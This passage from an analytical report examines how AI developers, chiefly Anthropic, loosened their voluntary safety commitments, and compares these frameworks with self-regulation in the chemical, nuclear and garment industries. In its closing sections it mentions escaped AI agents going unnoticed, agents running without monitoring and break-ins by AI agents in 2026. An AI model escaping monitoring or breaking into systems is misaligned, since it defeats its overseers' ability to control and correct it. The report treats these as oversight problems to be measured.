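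Voluntary frameworks can affect developers indirectly when lawmakers reuse them. Williams and Freund describe the frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. But in February 2024, when only Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks, a California senator introduced a bill requiring developers to write safety plans. The governor vetoed it that September. Legislators therefore wanted such a law before most companies had written frameworks, although the existing ones probably influenced what the later laws required.

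In all three cases, keeping the promise was affordable. Anthropic describes the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards as reasonable, and writing a framework costs a large company little. Keeping a promise to stop work on a model could cost far more.

### How Anthropic dropped its pause commitment

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It later weakened this commitment in two stages.

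| Version | What Anthropic promised | When it could relax the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause training or delay release if the required safeguards were not ready | In an "extreme emergency", such as a rival so reckless that global catastrophe was imminent |
| 2, from October 2024 | To reduce the risk promptly with temporary measures, and to pause training in some cases | If a rival had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
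| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay if it has a clear lead, or if its rivals take the same precautions | The promise does not apply unless one of those conditions holds |

The 2024 revision attracted much less attention than the 2026 one. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers change their frameworks, Zhu (2026) found that Anthropic's published account of the 2024 revision did not mention the softer wording on pauses. If Anthropic used the broader escape clause, it would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

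In February 2026 Anthropic removed the remaining language implying that it would pause unilaterally. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of a *TIME* report, Dario Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously. The directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected to protect the company's mission therefore supported the change.

Anthropic gave several reasons. It had expected thresholds to settle arguments about danger, but its models passed most of the quick biology tests, and the results left it unclear whether the models could help someone build a weapon. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time researchers finished. It had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but US politics had moved towards competitiveness and growth.

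Anthropic's strongest reason for dropping the promise was that some future safeguards might be impossible to achieve. The think tank RAND has described a level of security meant to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights, and considers it "currently not possible". A company that promised to pause until it reached that level might have to stop indefinitely while its rivals continued. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic could have kept the promise and defined the higher safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it decided that this would defeat the policy's purpose.

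These reasons support changing the policy more strongly than they support this particular change. If test results may be ambiguous, a company can decide beforehand which ones will count as a failure. If one safeguard is impossible, it can still promise to pause when the safeguards it can build are not in place. Anthropic kept its existing protections, so the revision weakened its promises about future measures but not its current practice.

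### What supporters and critics made of the change

Williams and Freund gave a mixed verdict in a blog post for GovAI, a research organisation, though the views were their own. They thought Anthropic had three realistic choices: keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the last. A company relying on the escape clause would have been tempted to argue that its own model added little danger even when that was untrue.

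They still thought Anthropic had become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and breaking a promise to pause would have brought intense public scrutiny. They expected a much weaker reaction if the company called a danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and released the model anyway. They were less worried about this than others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to pause. They also argued that a company that blames competition for its choices should push harder for regulation. Amodei's proposals for legislation later in 2026 partly address that criticism.

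The critics complained mainly about trust. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited Anthropic with announcing the change before it needed to break the old rule, but argued that it had still broken a promise people had relied on. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. When someone complained in an online discussion that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear".

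Habryka considered the old policy unworkable and did not want Anthropic to keep it, but he thought a company that makes an unworkable promise should be accountable for breaking it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone, said he had never believed the policy.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answered some of this on the day of the announcement in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a personal post. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he accepted that people could easily have thought the company was binding itself. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, said the company had misjudged how politics and cooperation would develop, and that its new promises of disclosure still had some force.

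People who felt misled in 2026 had reasonable grounds, although Karnofsky is right that the policy contained an escape clause. The second version of that clause applied when a rival had already crossed a threshold or was about to, so that Anthropic would add only a little to an existing danger. Version 3 allows Anthropic to cross first, as Mowshowitz points out. Anyone who relied on the company's summary of the 2024 revision would also not have learned that the wording on pauses had become softer.

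In the example of Alder and Birch, the two invented developers deciding whether to race, a promise to pause works only if a developer would lose more by breaking it than it would gain by racing. Anthropic lost some trust when it dropped its commitment, but evidently expected to lose more by keeping it. Mowshowitz has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a long and costly pause.

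### Similar changes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Other developers have also loosened their rules. Zhu quotes the old and new wording of these changes.

| Company | Earlier wording | Later wording | Did the company point out the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | It would continue to give outside researchers and governments access to models | It may use outside evaluators at its discretion | No |
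| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A research threshold at which AI progress was substantially faster, for example twice the rate of 2020 to 2024 | A threshold at which progress was substantially faster than "historical rates" | Partly. It reported that it had "sharpened" its thresholds |
| Meta, 2026 | "Do not release" a high-risk model | Release it if safeguards demonstrably reduce the risk to moderate | Yes |

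OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. When deciding whether to release a model, Google DeepMind can now consider how much risk the model would add beyond what competitors' models already pose.

Such clauses are dangerous because one company's use of its clause can trigger another's. If Alder and Birch both have one, the first to release a poorly protected model allows the other to do the same. The least careful company at the frontier then sets the standard for all of them. Anthropic's 2024 clause at least required it to lobby for regulation if it lowered its safeguards.

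Meta's change is easier to defend. If a safeguard reduces a model's risk to a moderate level, there is little reason to forbid the release. But the new rule makes the job of Meta's testers harder, because they have to judge whether the safeguard would withstand a determined attacker. It also gives less protection if they are wrong, because users who have downloaded a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

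The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the weakening of pause commitments "moving the goalposts", according to Axios. The criticism is fair where a company replaced a number with a vague phrase, as Google DeepMind did, but less so where a company explained a change openly and gave a technical reason for it.

### Counting 306 changed commitments

Zhu's study shows how typical these examples are. Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one. Zhu then compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from the seven developers that had issued at least two, matching each commitment in the older version with its counterpart in the newer one. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how firm it was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a bad result.

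The older versions contained 536 commitments, counting some more than once because they survived several revisions. Companies materially changed 306 of them, and in 230 of those cases, or 75 per cent, they weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Those 230 were about 43 per cent of all the older commitments. Another 43 per cent stayed much the same, and 14 per cent became stronger.

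The 75 per cent figure excludes the 173 new commitments that Zhu counted. If each of those counts as an improvement, companies strengthened or added about 250 commitments and weakened, removed or relocated 230. The frameworks therefore became longer even as many existing commitments became weaker, though a third of the additions came from a single revision by Meta. New commitments may be less demanding than existing ones, and the count gives every commitment equal weight, so Microsoft's decision to discuss improvements to its framework once a year instead of twice counts as much as the loss of a promise to pause.

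Zhu also checked whether someone who read only a company's own account of a revision would know what had changed. Companies published an account for eight of the twelve revisions, which together contained 392 material changes, including additions. xAI published no account for any of its four revisions.

| What the company's account told readers | Share of the 392 changes |
|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 36% |
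| Only the general area that changed, or the change without its direction | 34% |
| Nothing about the change | 30% |

Companies did not fully announce 64 per cent of the changes, including 30 per cent that they did not announce at all and 34 per cent that they announced only in part. They left 70 per cent of weakened commitments less than fully announced, compared with 52 per cent of strengthened ones. The share with no announcement at all was nearly the same for both, so companies were about as likely to mention the general area of a change either way, but they were vaguer when they had weakened a commitment.

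A long explanation of a revision can still leave out changes. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision ran to about 14,000 words but did not fully announce 58 of the 86 changes, including 27 it did not mention at all. A marked-up copy of the old text would have shown every change. Anthropic publishes one for most of its revisions but did not for this one, its largest.

### How far to trust a study coded by Claude

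Claude, a language model made by one of the companies in the study, did the initial classification of these changes across all 710 entries. Zhu, who had also formed the hypothesis and written the rules, then decided the disputed cases. No other person classified the changes independently.

Zhu ran the same model three more times and got largely consistent answers. This shows Claude applied the rules steadily, but a model can make the same mistake each time. Two other Claude models also classified a sample of 50 entries. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material and which way it went, but their agreement scores on whether the company had announced it were only 0.59 and 0.60. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and researchers usually want at least 0.667 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

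After Zhu rechecked the disputed cases in the final review, the lenient estimate of unannounced changes fell from 53 to 30 per cent, while the share of changes that weakened a commitment fell only from 77 to 75 per cent. The finding that most changes weakened commitments is therefore much more reliable than the estimate of how many went unannounced. There is also no obvious sign that Claude's classifications favoured Anthropic, since 56 of the 60 changes to existing commitments in the company's February revision were classified as weakening them. Two or three people who had not seen the results could settle much of the remaining doubt by classifying a few hundred entries.

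Even a perfect count would not explain why companies loosened their commitments. Some early promises were naive, and companies should correct those as they learn from experience. But learning from experience doesn't explain well why a company would drop a measurable limit. xAI once said it would deploy only systems that were dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. In June 2026 it replaced that undemanding limit with a general promise to judge whether risks were acceptable, so outsiders lost a way to check its decision.

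California's rule that large developers must give reasons for changing a framework does not seem to have stopped them from making changes without fully announcing them. Companies have published accounts of five revisions since the rule took effect in January 2026, and they did not fully announce 67 per cent of the changes in those revisions. The figure was 60 per cent for the three earlier revisions with published accounts. Eight revisions are too few to show a trend, but Zhu proposes a remedy that would take little work, which is requiring companies to list each material change and say whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker.

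### Anthropic's pace and its call to slow down

On 5 November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic had probably been improving its models about twice as fast since October 2025 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR did not measure whether Anthropic sped up after Amodei called for slower AI progress. He published his essay in September 2026, eight weeks before the report and less than seven weeks before the study ended. Work that Anthropic slowed down in late September might not have affected the results by then.

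Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the non-profit's public report centres on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny gives a central estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate of progress (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. The gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, which would make the recent acceleration look larger than it was.

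According to Chan and Huamani, METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, and saw no shortage of computing power or data slowing progress. Members of METR's team disagreed on some points, and the team warned that the acceleration might apply only to tasks that a computer can grade. Anthropic did not immediately respond to the Associated Press's request for comment.

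Outsiders could easily have missed the acceleration in AI progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could support the view that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. The unreleased models made the acceleration clear. A developer could therefore promise to slow down, then release models less often while continuing at full speed internally.

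The finding shows what the company was doing when Amodei wrote his essay, and how little its existing promises had restrained it. It does not show that he was insincere. He warned in the essay that AI was advancing drastically faster because it was helping to build its successors.

Before the February revision, Anthropic's policy would have required it to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level once a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher. Greater acceleration would have brought stricter requirements. The revised policy has a single research threshold, roughly a doubling of progress because of AI. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the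 study or see the redacted evidence. If Anthropic agrees, it will have to disclose more, but whether it has to delay will still depend on its rivals.

METR could test whether the call to slow down had any effect by repeating its measurement in the spring of 2027 with the same index and the same access. A lower growth rate would not prove that the call worked, since progress might have slowed for technical reasons. All of the biggest US developers endorsed the call, so there would be no similar company to compare them with.

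On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision to drop the pause commitment, according to *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (The Next Web, 2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

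The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. But their number shows that dropping a well-known promise can still damage a company's reputation nine months later. It is less clear whether this makes other developers more careful. Anthropic had promised more than most of its rivals and explained its retreat more openly, so a cautious executive at another company might conclude it is safer never to make such a promise.

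## What self-regulation achieved in other industries

AI developers are too few, and their pledges too recent, to show whether an industry can restrain itself. Chemical makers, nuclear operators and clothing brands have much longer records. In all three industries, companies responded to a disaster by agreeing on rules for themselves that went beyond the law. Economists call this *industry self-regulation*. The schemes differed greatly in who checked the companies and what a company lost by breaking the rules.

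### Chemicals: a code without penalties

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and most Americans did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

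The members wrote the rules, including six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes told companies to keep reducing waste but not by how much, so a company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's directors described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so by 2000.

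In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members became cleaner. US law had required larger factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals since 1987, so King and Lenox could follow 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies over ten years. They weighted each chemical by its danger, counting a pound of arsenic as heavily as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol, and compared each plant with others of its size in the same line of business.

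Companies that joined were dirtier than their peers to begin with and then improved more slowly. When King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between companies, the gap in improvement was no longer statistically significant, but that test is weak because it relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half, so a member could truthfully advertise large cuts even though non-members were doing at least as well.

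The comparison is difficult because companies chose whether to join. If those with the hardest pollution problems were the most eager to join, they might have improved slowly even without joining. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, looked for factors that would push a company to join without directly affecting the plant they were studying. These included conditions at the company's other plants. For example, strict rules in New Jersey might make it cheaper for a company to meet the programme's standards, and so encourage it to join. Its Louisiana plant would then become a member too, although the New Jersey rules would not directly affect that plant's pollution.

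Using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase would cancel more than three years of that decline. In a working version of the study, they had found a smaller increase, and only in some of their calculations. The finding that members did no better is therefore more secure than the estimated size of the increase.

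Joining a clean-up programme could make a company dirtier. King and Lenox suggest that membership can act as a "smoke screen". If every member has the same badge, campaigners and regulators find it harder to identify the worst polluters, and a company under less pressure may make less effort.

Members did better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that joining the programme prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69 per cent. Another method gave a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents. Both methods showed a benefit, probably because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, whereas pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Similarly, an AI developer has its own reasons to stop thieves from copying its model weights, regardless of any commitments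 it has signed, but weaker reasons to prevent harm to strangers.

### What outside certification added

The association gradually tightened its checks. Members began reviewing one another's management in 1996, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014). In 1992, campaigners had phoned 192 plants to ask about policies that the programme required them to make public, and 58 per cent responded. When they repeated the exercise in 1998, only 25 per cent were willing and able to share the information. From 2005, every member had to obtain a certificate from an outside auditor and renew it every three years.

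Two studies found no clear benefit from adding outside audits to Responsible Care, the chemical industry's weak voluntary safety and environmental programme. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions, though an early draft had reported an improvement. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants. These averages do not rule out a small benefit, and the easiest safety improvements may have come before the audits began.

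The audits did not cut pollution, probably because of what the auditors checked. The American Chemistry Council, as the association is now called, says the audits confirm that a company has a management system for continual improvement. A company can have such a system and still pollute. In the Gujarat experiment, where better audits did cut pollution, auditors measured emissions.

### Nuclear power: ratings, insurance and a regulator

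On 28 March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Later that year, the US utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to raise safety standards at all their plants. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO ever since. INPO has 22 members and a budget of about $110 million, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026 by the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

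INPO writes its standards with the industry and often sets them above the legal minimum. Its inspectors and experts borrowed from other utilities visit each plant about every two years. They watch people at work and put control-room crews through simulated emergencies. They then score the plant from 1 to 5 and explain the score to the utility's chief executive. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, called the process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" (Camacho, 2026, *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*).

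*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, describes an annual conference at which INPO's president showed chief executives each company's scores, by name. The public never saw the scores, but executives who ran similar plants did, and they knew that another accident could close all their plants. Rees thought this peer pressure had helped to transform the industry.

A bad score also costs a utility money, because INPO gives its reports to an insurer that the utilities own together, and the results affect each member's rates. INPO can suspend a member that refuses to improve. By 2007 it had never needed to, but a suspended utility would have struggled to get insurance, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Federal rules require reactor owners to insure their sites, so a utility without insurance could not easily keep operating.

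INPO has no legal authority over the utilities, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The NRC holds the power to close a plant, and King and Lenox, borrowing a phrase from Rees, call it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". If INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules and not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC finds out.

Rees recounts how these pressures combined at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant. INPO had criticised the plant for years, but it hadn't changed enough. In March 1987 the NRC shut it down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner that its recovery plan was inadequate, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure alone had failed, but it worked much better once the closed plant was losing money every day.

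### Why the nuclear record cannot isolate INPO's effect

US nuclear plants improved greatly after 1979. A plant's *capacity factor* is the electricity it produces as a share of the most it could produce, and a *scram* is an emergency shutdown of the reactor.

| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Typical capacity factor | 63% | Above 91% |
| Automatic scrams a year at a typical plant | 6 | 0 |
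| Workers' radiation doses and accident rates | – | About one seventh of the earlier level |

These figures come from INPO, and performance has mostly stayed high since then. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, from the industry's lobby group, NEI, reports that risk, as modelled by the NRC, fell by a factor of three to seven as plants became more reliable.

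But every utility joined INPO at about the same time, so there are no similar US plants outside it to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that most concentrated industries have this problem. The NRC also ordered new equipment and emergency procedures after Three Mile Island. From the late 1990s, many states opened their electricity markets to competition, which gave owners a stronger reason to keep reactors running, and large operators bought plants from smaller ones. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, estimated that these market changes raised reactors' output by about 10 per cent.

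The absence of another meltdown is weaker evidence than it seems. About 100 US reactors have run for 45 years since the accident, or about 4,500 reactor-years. By the rule of three, that record is consistent with a meltdown rate as high as one in 1,500 reactor-years, or one about every 16 years for today's fleet. There has also been at least one serious near miss. In 2002, after more than two decades of peer inspections, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the reactor's thick steel lid, leaving only a thin lining.

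INPO probably made nuclear plants safer, because its inspectors found specific faults and utilities fixed them. Nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without it.

### Garments: a contract that unions could enforce

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka, Bangladesh, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors working under voluntary codes of conduct had already visited factories in the building. Within weeks, clothing brands began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety with trade unions. More than 180 companies joined, according to IBTimes UK's *Audit at Garment Factories in Bangladesh Finds Over 80,000 Safety Hazards*.

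Unlike Responsible Care, the Accord was a legally binding contract. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on its governing committee, and independent engineers inspected the factories. If an owner refused to make repairs, every signatory had to stop buying from that factory. Unions could take a brand to arbitration for neglecting its duties, and in 2018 one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million to settle such a case. *Binding Power* (Anner, 2018) credits this combination with changing how buyers behaved and giving factory owners a strong incentive to repair their buildings.

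| Date | Factories | Hazards found | Corrected and verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round of inspections | More than 1,100 | More than 80,000 | – |
| 2018 | 1,621 | 131,953 | 74% |
| June 2026 | 1,773 | 156,325 | 81% |

The 2026 figures come from the RMG Sustainability Council's *Remediation Progress Rate Report* (2026). Brands, unions and factory owners jointly run the council, which took over the inspections in 2020. In January 2026 it changed how it calculates progress, so the last two percentages are not strictly comparable.

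Expensive repairs have been slow. By June 2026, inspectors had confirmed 92 per cent of electrical repairs, but only 55 per cent of fire alarm repairs and 52 per cent of repairs to sprinklers and similar systems. Nearly 30,000 hazards of all kinds still lacked a confirmed repair 13 years after the collapse.

The inspectors have been much stricter about immediate dangers. They found critical faults in 641 boilers. By June, owners had repaired 51 per cent of these and shut down the rest, some permanently. Few AI safety frameworks have a similar record of shutdowns.

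The figures measure repairs rather than lives saved, and again there is no clean comparison. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies set up a separate scheme without unions as signatories. When it closed in 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93 per cent of their repairs. Legal force may therefore explain less of the Accord's success than Anner suggests. But the two schemes shared some factories and had similar building standards, so the Accord may have contributed to the other scheme's results.

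The brands also limited their binding commitments to building safety. Anner found that they kept pressing suppliers for lower prices, and that Bangladesh's government rejected more applications to register unions in late 2014 and 2015. An enforceable contract can change the practices it covers without making the companies more responsible in general.

### What made some schemes stronger

| | Responsible Care | INPO | Bangladesh Accord |
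|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rules | Member companies | INPO and the utilities | Brands and unions |
| Who checks | At first each company checked itself; outside auditors from 2005 | INPO staff and experts from other utilities | Independent engineers |
| What a violator can lose | Membership, in theory | Standing among peers, cheaper insurance and, if the NRC acts, its licence to operate | Factories lose customers; brands face arbitration |
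| What researchers or inspectors measured | Toxic emissions and accidents | Output, shutdowns, radiation doses and injuries | Hazards found and repaired |
| Result | Pollution no better and perhaps worse; fewer accidents in the early years | Large improvement, for several possible reasons | Most hazards repaired, without a clean comparison |

In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King, who co-wrote the 2000 study of Responsible Care, later identified three features of effective schemes: pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, impartial checks, and a forum where members can revise the rules. The three cases broadly fit this description and suggest that a shared reputation can also help. AI developers only partly meet these conditions.

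The chemical industry's experience suggests that outside auditors should check results as well as paperwork. A model's danger is harder to measure than pollution, but auditors can count useful things such as how long staff used a new model before testing finished, how many of a company's agents run without monitoring, and how many hours an escaped agent went unnoticed. King and Lenox could do their study only because a law made every large plant report the same figures. Legislators could require the same of AI developers, although good figures on routine failures would be of little use in estimating the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

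The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) relies on experts borrowed from other utilities. In AI, experts borrowed from other developers would see a rival's secrets, so evaluators who work for no developer are a better choice, provided they can compare companies as INPO does.

INPO can escalate its sanctions from a low score to higher insurance costs, a talk with the company's directors and suspension. Responsible Care had few options between friendly advice and expulsion, and an association seldom wants to expel a member that pays its dues. Like INPO, the Frontier Model Forum has a small membership that exchanges warnings privately, but it does not publish any scheme for inspecting or rating its members, and a developer could leave without losing its models or customers.

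The nuclear industry's insurance arrangement would be difficult to copy for AI. The nuclear insurer has good reason to study INPO's reports because it pays when a plant fails, whereas many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI losses. A law could require frontier developers to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to demand inspections. But no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes that developers describe, so premiums would reflect only the smaller risks.

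The Accord is easier to adapt. Each developer could sign a contract with an outside body, allowing that body to take the developer to arbitration for skipping a promised test or shutting out an evaluator. A binding duty to test carries much less legal risk under US competition law than a joint promise to pause. But developers would have to sign voluntarily, and the clothing brands did so only after more than 1,100 deaths had made refusal embarrassing.

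Nuclear utilities shared a reputation, so an accident at one plant threatened them all. In 1979 most of them sold power in separate territories and had almost nothing to gain from a neighbour's failure. AI developers compete for the same customers, so one company may benefit from another's accident. A bank alarmed by OpenAI's agents, for example, can move its work to Anthropic. A public backlash or a harsh law would still hurt all the developers, which gives them some reason to help one another. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) maintains that its members kept sharing safety information after electricity markets opened to competition, which suggests that rivals can still cooperate.

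King and Lenox warn that an industry body can protect its members by improving their image instead of their conduct. This works because a polluting company loses only if people notice, whereas fishermen who overfish reduce their own catch. AI developers will face the same temptation as long as outsiders depend on them to disclose incidents.

Chemical makers had regulators too, so having one was clearly not enough to make self-regulation work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) strengthened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) because it posed a credible legal threat. The NRC could shut a plant, and INPO had to make sure that violations reached it. An AI developer's contract with its evaluators could similarly require them to tell a regulator about any breach of the law that the company had not reported. This would work best in California and the European Union, where regulators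 already have powers to use.

A successful scheme can also weaken the regulator behind it. Camacho reports that Nieh has defended plans for fewer federal inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. New companies have also been slow to join. By April 2026, only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. Some of the others said they might join later, and one argued that it was too early to commit. Newcomers have not lived through the accident that frightened the older companies, and they see the costs of membership before the benefits. An AI scheme built around today's leading developers would have the same difficulty recruiting new ones.

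The number of companies in a scheme matters less than it may seem. A small group can agree and notice cheating more easily, which helped the utilities. But if one of only six members leaves, the scheme loses a large part of the industry, so the threat to leave gives each member a lot of power over the rules.

AI developers may also have less time to correct a weak scheme. The chemical industry took 16 years to move from self-assessment to compulsory outside audits, and it had that time because each year's pollution did limited damage. The accident at Three Mile Island warned the nuclear utilities, who were lucky that the containment building held in most of the radiation even though the reactor was ruined. They set up INPO within nine months, and it began inspecting plants the following year. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 were arguably a similar warning, serious enough to frighten the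 industry without doing irreversible harm. The White House accord followed faster than INPO did, but it has no common ratings, no insurer that relies on such ratings and no requirement to report failures to a regulator.
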